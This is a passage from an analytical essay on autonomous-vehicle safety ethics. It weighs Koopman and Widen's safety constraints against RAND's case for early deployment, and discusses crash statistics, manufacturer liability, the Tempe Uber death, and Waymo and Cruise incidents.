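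In *Five Principles for Regulation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2022) trace part of the difference to cheap insurance policies that limit what their holders can claim, and to the cost of suing over a defective product. They want cities to review test plans so that low-income neighborhoods do not bear a disproportionate risk. If a company must concentrate its testing in such a neighborhood, they say it should offset the added risk with precautions such as a second safety driver. They also want companies to carry insurance of at least $11.6 million per person, the federal government's 2020 figure for the value of a life.

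Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department reported took place around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. They acknowledge that it is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. Robotaxis will get in the way of fire trucks most often where there are the most fire trucks, so the count shows who bore the burden but not that companies singled the district out.

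Poorer people may also have the most to gain from safer cars. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that they tend to drive older cars with worse crash-test ratings, on worse roads and with fewer trauma centers nearby. If they could afford to ride in AVs, a delay would harm them too.

### Thresholds instead of a score

The 2024 paper ends with six criteria for acceptable safety. Koopman's 2026 essay has eight, which he calls constraints.

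| Koopman and Widen, 2024 | Koopman, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance in comparable conditions | Positive risk balance against comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Little risk transfer, and none onto vulnerable groups | No substantive rise in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| No negligent driving, and good defensive driving | Three constraints: nothing that could cost a human driver their license; defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's; obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to |
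| Conformance to industry safety standards | Conformance to safety and security standards |
| Regulators' requirements, applied risk by risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Ethical and equity concerns | No separate constraint |
| No separate criterion | No rise in harm from the transportation system as a whole |

Equity is no longer a separate item on the list, although the ban on risk transfer covers part of it. The essay mentions serving people with impaired mobility only as one of several further conditions for practical success, alongside passenger comfort and profit.

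Each constraint addresses a problem that others miss. Koopman imagines a city full of AVs that all drive like an average 18-year-old. Regulators might have no specific defect to recall, yet the roads could be more dangerous than they are now. Positive risk balance would rule out that fleet, but it does not limit how much people travel. If risk per mile falls by 20 percent but cheap robotaxis increase driving by 30 percent, deaths rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A reader commented under the essay that extra trips also have value, and that society would not accept a 40 mph limit on interstates just because it reduced crashes.

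An AV must meet all the constraints at once. Koopman takes this from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means setting a standard for "good enough" and accepting an option that meets it instead of searching for the best one. In *Redefining Safety*, he and Widen want engineers to define "acceptable" as meeting every safety constraint.

The alternative is a single score that gives some deaths more weight than others. In Goodall's example, the score is 1,000 − 100w, where w is the weight of a pedestrian's death relative to an occupant's. The AV passes if w is below 10. In the robotaxi case, if only pedestrians still died, the score would be 32,478 − 15,044w, and the AV would fail once w reached about 2.2.

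Koopman agrees that choosing the weights is hard, but he thinks a weighted score is wrong in principle because it lets a company offset harm in one place with lives saved in another. He asks, for example, how many red lights a car might run in return for one passenger saved. A weighted score also lets one group's safety concerns outweigh another's.

Thresholds also require numbers, and they produce odd results near the limit. If the limit were a 1 percent rise in pedestrian deaths, about 75 a year, a fleet that added 80 pedestrian deaths and prevented 20,000 other deaths would fail, while one that added 70 and prevented 100 would pass. Koopman would give everyone affected a say in setting the thresholds, but he does not explain what should happen if they disagree.

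### The cost of waiting

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks people die because society demands perfect machines and tolerates bad human drivers. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead traffic signals, but some stopped to wait for instructions from remote staff, and videos of them made the news. Nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths get no such attention. Slotkin thinks this is partly because nearly every driver believes they are better than average, so people compare the machine with an idealized version of themselves.

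Slotkin considers the stopped cars a failsafe that worked, but Koopman lists blocked intersections during a power cut among his risk hot spots, because a car that stops to reduce its own risk may hold up an ambulance.

Koopman has a good answer, however, to the objection that he demands perfection. Most of his constraints require no more than a competent human driver can do, and he writes that once an AV achieves positive risk balance, nobody should delay it to improve that balance further. He demanded more when large investments in AVs began, wanting them to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly to leave room for surprises. In 2022 he and Widen asked for cars "substantially better than the average unimpaired human driver." By 2026 he required a net safety record no worse than that of comparable human-driven cars, along with seven other constraints.

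Slotkin's complaint about delay is harder to answer. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports 36,640 US road deaths last year. A fleet that did 1 percent of the country's driving at half the usual risk would prevent about 183 deaths a year. If its makers held it back for a year to fix a fault that would have killed ten pedestrians, 183 more people would die overall, even after counting those ten. Koopman's constraints would also keep his school-crossing fleet off the road, so 40,000 people would die each year instead of 10,000.

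Koopman concedes in a footnote that acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints, and that the totals can improve later. When a reader of his newsletter asked whether many fewer deaths would justify worse performance in a few rare situations, he replied that people will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, because society will demand it, not because it is best on utilitarian grounds.

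Koopman and Widen expect companies that rely on net harm alone to lose people's trust, but this prediction doesn't show that the public would be right. Widen had objected to the Moral Machine, arguing that nobody can get ethics from a poll. The prediction still matters in practice, since a public that turned against AVs might delay them for much longer than a year. Koopman and Widen do not estimate how likely the loss of trust is or how many people would die as a result.

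Koopman has a better argument from fairness. In the robotaxi case, the deaths fall on people who don't benefit, and pedestrians who never ride have no reason to accept a higher risk for the sake of those who do. This supports a strict limit on risk transfer, but it doesn't support holding back the AVs that roll through stop signs, because those cars have made every pedestrian safer. The company should fix their software while they keep running, unless breaking the law is wrong regardless of its effect on total harm.

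### Trolley problems in ordinary traffic

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied how people would divide risk among road users when no crash is imminent. They showed a representative sample of Germans a picture of an AV driving between two other vehicles and asked them to move the AV left or right to one of 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and moving the AV closer to a vehicle made hitting that vehicle more likely. The middle position minimized the chance of any crash. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part.

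On average, participants moved the AV towards the car with fewer people in it, so they were not simply minimizing crashes. They did this even when they imagined themselves riding in the AV and the move raised their own risk. The shift was modest, about two positions for each one-unit increase in the ratio of passengers. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was only marginally significant.

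A made-up example shows why driving midway between two cars may not be best. An empty AV drives between a car with five people and a car with one. If it stays in the middle, it hits each car once in a million passes and kills everyone in the car it hits, for a total of two collisions and six deaths. If it moves towards the car with one person, it might hit the fuller car 0.6 times and the other 1.6 times per million passes. Collisions then rise to 2.2 and deaths fall to 4.6, but the lone driver's risk rises by 60 percent.

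Krügel and Uhl call this a continuous trolley problem, and they conclude that AV ethics should move from unavoidable crashes to ordinary maneuvers. This supports Koopman's view of where attention should go, but it also undercuts his description of the trolley problem as irrelevant. Choosing a lane position, like choosing whether to pull the switch, requires deciding whether it is permissible to endanger one person more in order to endanger five people less. Braking does not remove that choice, because the car has to drive somewhere in the lane. Koopman's doubts about perception still apply to counting the passengers in other cars, but a car only needs to recognize a bicycle to give it more room.

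The 2024 paper comes close to accepting this, since it treats the trolley problem as a deliberate kind of risk transfer. But unlike a trolley case, ordinary traffic exposes the same people to risk repeatedly, which favors Koopman's approach. Someone who is alone in a car today may be in a full one tomorrow, so a rule that favors fuller cars could leave nearly everybody safer over the years. A wheelchair user whom the software fails to recognize, however, bears the added risk every day.

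## Who decides to deploy, and who answers for ordinary failures

In 2021, Koopman ranked the question of who decides that an AV is ready above the trolley problem. In the United States, the manufacturer decides. Koopman and Widen explain that manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and that no regulator approves a car before its release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can pursue a recall, but often does so only after many complaints or several injuries. In Europe, independent testers examine a new model, and a government then issues a certificate.

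In his discussion with colleagues, Koopman wanted companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, including his own UL 4600, before deployment and to explain credibly why their cars would be safe. Many developers would not commit to this. Widen had looked at what one of them, Aurora Innovation, told investors when it went public. Aurora did not disclose in its filing whether it would remove its safety drivers only once it was highly confident that the computer drove more safely than a person, or earlier, in the hope that the computer would improve.

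### Losses now, gains later

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing AVs when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with holding them back until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they explored.

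RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, AVs go on sale in 2020, are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, and do 80 percent of the country's driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, nearly perfect AVs go on sale in 2040 and catch on faster, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The result depends on the 20-year head start and on the assumption that AVs improve by driving, so that a large fleet improves faster than a small one.

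Kalra did not conclude that 10 percent was the right threshold. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than any delay, and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two. (Her husband had co-founded an AV company. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

In the roundtable, Widen criticized a bolder policy, which he called "losses now, gains later." A company following it would release AVs while they were still more dangerous than human drivers, trusting its engineers to "patch their way to perfection." Widen thought this looked a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. He and Koopman later added that future gains need discounting, partly because they may never arrive. If a company accepts 100 extra deaths now for a 30 percent chance of preventing 300 later, it can expect to prevent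 only 90 deaths.

This objection does not apply to RAND's early scenario, because its AVs are safer than the average driver from the first day. Koopman's position in 2026 is close to RAND's on this point, since he would not delay an AV that already had a positive risk balance in order to improve that balance. The practical disagreement is over whether anyone can know before release that an AV is 10 percent safer rather than 10 percent more dangerous.

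Widen returned to the ethics of deployment in a 2023 article, *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"*. The term "AV Problem" invites comparison with the trolley problem. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) makes the comparison directly, likening the argument for early deployment to pulling the lever to save five people. In Widen's terms, this would be a trolley case rather than the trolley problem.

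Deploying AVs resembles the trolley problem in that some people may die so that more can live. But the person at the switch has two options and no time, while a company can keep testing with safety drivers, and a government can promote other technology. Koopman told the roundtable that automatic emergency braking would probably save more lives than AVs in the short term, because carmakers could fit it to every new car immediately. The person at the switch also diverts an existing danger, whereas a company that releases an AV more dangerous than a human driver adds a new one, which Thomson thought impermissible even to save five. Her principle counts much more against the practice Widen criticizes than against RAND's scenario.

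### How long the evidence takes

Deaths are rare per mile, so a fleet has to drive a long way before its death rate can be estimated reliably. Koopman and Widen use a US figure of one death per 74 million miles. If AVs had the same death rate, the chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be e^(−m/74). That chance falls to 5 percent at 74 × ln 20, or about 222 million miles. A company whose cars drove that far without a death could be 95 percent confident that they were no more deadly than average. For the 20 percent confidence Koopman asked about in 2019, it would need only about 17 million miles without a death.

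A single death raises the requirement to about 351 million miles, and a second raises it to about 466 million. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026. That is slightly fewer than the 2.7 deaths expected over that distance at the average rate, but a fleet with exactly the average rate would have two or fewer about half the time.

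RAND's threshold is even harder to verify. To distinguish a 10 percent reduction in deaths from chance, the fleet would typically have to drive 20 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would kill about 270 people. Nobody can drive that far before deployment. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is strong for one company. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

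Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports of passenger-car crashes in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adds crashes that were not reported to the police, since NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. That correction favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

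Waymo also counts every crash, whoever was at fault, as Koopman and Widen wanted companies to do. They gave the example of a robotaxi fleet that brakes so unexpectedly that other cars hit it from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes were 48 percent below the human benchmark, a smaller improvement than the 96 percent at intersections.

Koopman also objects that Waymo's benchmark is the average human driver, rather than the comparable one he asks for, and that robotaxis drive some miles with nobody inside to injure. Empty miles cannot explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians, however. These problems could shrink the 82 percent considerably without eliminating it.

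His objection about the future is more serious. Each software update, equipment change or new area makes past data a weaker guide to what the cars will do next. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate was 90 percent below the human rate, but in Los Angeles it was only 65 percent below, mainly because human drivers there crash less. Freeways are a clearer example, because no amount of driving on city streets would have revealed the fault that Waymo's cars had there. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* reports that Waymo received permission to use freeways around three cities only in November 2025. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that in June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,900 robotaxis because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones, and that it suspended freeway rides.

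Koopman and Widen also point out that the same software drives every car in a fleet. When one person makes a mistake, other drivers do not make it at the same moment, but a faulty update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdrew it. The formula that gives 222 million miles does not account for this, because it assumes that deaths occur independently.

Waymo agrees that no perfect comparison exists, and told Gizmodo that it matches its human benchmarks to the driving its cars do. It also publishes its mileage voluntarily, which other companies do not, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could therefore analyze Waymo's crash rate but not calculate anyone else's. Replying to a reader of his newsletter, Koopman called Waymo's claims overstated and added that they would not apply to other companies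 even if they were true. The second point is hard to dispute. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes the transportation writer David Zipper, who went further in January 2026 and wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. That is too skeptical about injuries on the streets where Waymo has driven most, but still fair about deaths.

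### A human standard for the computer driver

If we cannot tell from the statistics in advance whether an AV is safe, it matters more who pays when one drives badly. Koopman and Widen propose holding the computer driver to the same standard of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer responsible when the computer driver falls short.

In their example, a licensed driver switches on a car's autonomous mode, reclines the seat and falls asleep, as the manufacturer's slogan suggests. An hour later the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. The police arrest the sleeping occupant for negligent homicide.

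If the occupant had been driving, running the light would have broken a traffic law, and a driver who does that without an excuse, such as brake failure, automatically breaches the duty of care. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The pedestrian's family would still have to prove that running the light caused the death, which would not be difficult here. But the occupant was asleep, and a computer cannot pay damages. Under the proposal, a court would consider whether a human driver who ran that light would have been negligent. A human driver would have been, so the manufacturer would pay, and nobody would have to find out why the software missed the light.

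The main alternative is product liability, which the German Ethics Commission preferred. The family would sue over a defect in the car, as they might over a faulty airbag. Koopman and Widen would keep this option but think ordinary negligence law is cheaper and quicker for everyday crashes. Proving a defect in software that learned from examples requires experts, and someone with a modest injury might spend more on experts than the claim is worth.

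Product liability has an advantage when a computer driver fails to avoid a crash that no human could have avoided. A computer never gets tired and can look in every direction at once, so it may be able to avoid some of these crashes. A human standard of care would excuse the failure, but under product liability a plaintiff could still argue that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a third option, a single federal system of manufacturer responsibility, because carmakers dislike that product liability varies from state to state. Koopman and Widen's proposal would leave much of that variation in place, since states also differ on negligence, including whether people who were partly at fault can recover anything.

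Koopman and Widen argue that a manufacturer should not be excused for a crash even if its cars have halved the death rate, because courts do not accept that kind of defense from people. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is still guilty after 40 years with a perfect record. Guilt depends on what happened in the particular case, and a good record can only reduce the penalty.

This argument is stronger for compensation than it was for deployment. Holding back a fleet that saves lives leads to more deaths, but making its manufacturer pay for a negligent crash leaves the cars on the road. The manufacturer also still benefits from a good record, because a fleet with half as many negligent crashes should face about half as many claims. Criminal punishment is harder to transfer to a company, which cannot serve a prison sentence. Koopman and Widen also describe US law on who is accountable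 for a computer driver's negligence as "anything but clear."

### The test driver in Tempe

The arrest of the sleeping occupant is imaginary, but prosecutors have already charged a test driver and not the company, after an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe on the night of March 18, 2018. The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver, reportedly distracted by a phone, did not notice her in time, although the view was clear enough and there was time to stop.

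Koopman and Widen list several technical causes. The object-tracking software had defects, its designers had expected pedestrians to cross only at crosswalks, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that the car's manufacturer had installed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver was not paying attention, but it also found profound deficiencies in the safety culture of Uber's AV division. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge. The driver accepted a plea deal on a felony endangerment charge and received supervised probation.

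Koopman and Widen regard this as the classic example of a moral crumple zone, a term that the researcher Madeleine Elish introduced. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if they had little real control.

The Tempe driver is not a pure example, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. Koopman and Widen accept that test drivers should answer for failing to do their job, but they object that Uber had made such a failure likely. People stop paying attention when they watch a system that nearly always works, and Uber's drivers did this work with little supervision and under onerous conditions. In their view, the main uncertainty was when such a crash would happen and which driver would be in the seat. Punishing that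 driver does little to make the next driver safer if the company keeps the same arrangements.

The industry revised its standard for test driving after the crash, but by early 2024 no company still operating publicly stated that it followed the standard. Koopman and Widen see the same pattern in Tesla's use of customers to test unfinished software. Tesla won an early civil trial by blaming the driver, and another driver accepted responsibility for a death in a plea deal. Making the manufacturer responsible would help only when the computer is driving, so a company could still avoid liability by keeping a person in the seat and calling that person the driver.

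### Could the car have avoided it?

The legal proposal depends on fault, but Koopman wants to leave fault out of judgments about safety. He thinks blame in ordinary crashes mainly determines who pays. If a court finds an AV 49 percent responsible for a crash and the other driver 51 percent, the company may call its car blameless, but its engineers still have something to fix. He would sort crashes, as in tennis, into forced errors, which the AV could not reasonably have avoided, and unforced errors.

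Koopman and Widen illustrate this with an example inspired by a 2022 robotaxi crash. An AV about to turn left at night detects a speeding car coming towards it in a lane reserved for turning. The AV predicts the car will slow down and turn, so it goes first. When the car keeps coming straight, the AV stops in its path and the two collide. The other driver was speeding and ignored the lane marking, and the company says the crash should not count against its record. But the AV could have waited a few seconds for the car to pass, and once it had begun to turn, stopping was probably the wrong reaction.

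Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, recounts how a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. A human driver had caused the first collision, and the second may have been unavoidable. But the software did not detect the woman under the car, which then pulled over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, lost its permit, and eventually closed. Eight months after the crash, a Waymo hooked a metal barrier while turning and pushed it along five parked cars as it tried to pull over. Bauranov wants NHTSA to be able to make every company test for a fault once one company has found it, as aviation regulators do. That would also give companies less say over when their cars are ready.

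Some failures never appear in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses more than 20 times in the last school year, according to Bauranov. By late January 2026, the NTSB was investigating such incidents in Austin. Waymo replied that none had led to a collision and that it was confident its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman thinks the available data suggest that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse, but he does not show how he got that figure. Even if it is wrong, the absence of a collision is weak evidence of safety, because a child could step out from in front of the bus.

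On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. Lorinc writes in *Robotaxis raise complex questions about safety, climate, and transit* that she got out of a vehicle near her school and ran across the street. The Waymo braked hard but knocked her down. She got up and returned to the curb with minor injuries. According to NHTSA's investigation document, which Koopman quotes, the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV.

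Waymo stressed that she appeared suddenly and said that a human driver would probably have hit her at a higher speed. Its model assumes a sober driver who always watches the road, and compares how quickly that driver and the computer would react once the child becomes visible. Koopman accepts that such models are useful but objects that they leave out what happens before that moment. A careful driver would have noticed the children and the double-parked cars and slowed down before anyone ran out. As the earlier example of stopping distances showed, approaching at a lower speed can prevent a collision when quick braking would only make it less severe.

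Koopman does not know whether the Waymo had slowed down. He assumes it had not, because the company would have said so if it had, but this is more a guess about public relations than evidence about the car. His test also risks hindsight bias, since almost any crash looks avoidable once everyone knows where the child was. He limits this risk by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver, who would slow down near a school but would not crawl past every parked SUV in the city.

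Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* objects that headlines about struck children and school buses obscure the possibility that AVs make fewer and less deadly mistakes overall. Waymo's figures support that: its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians through June 2026, where human drivers would have had 93. But the total doesn't show whether the company could have prevented this crash. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children nearby, which is essentially Koopman's question. Unlike most human drivers, a robotaxi keeps detailed recordings, so investigators should be able to establish its speed and what it had detected before the girl came into view.
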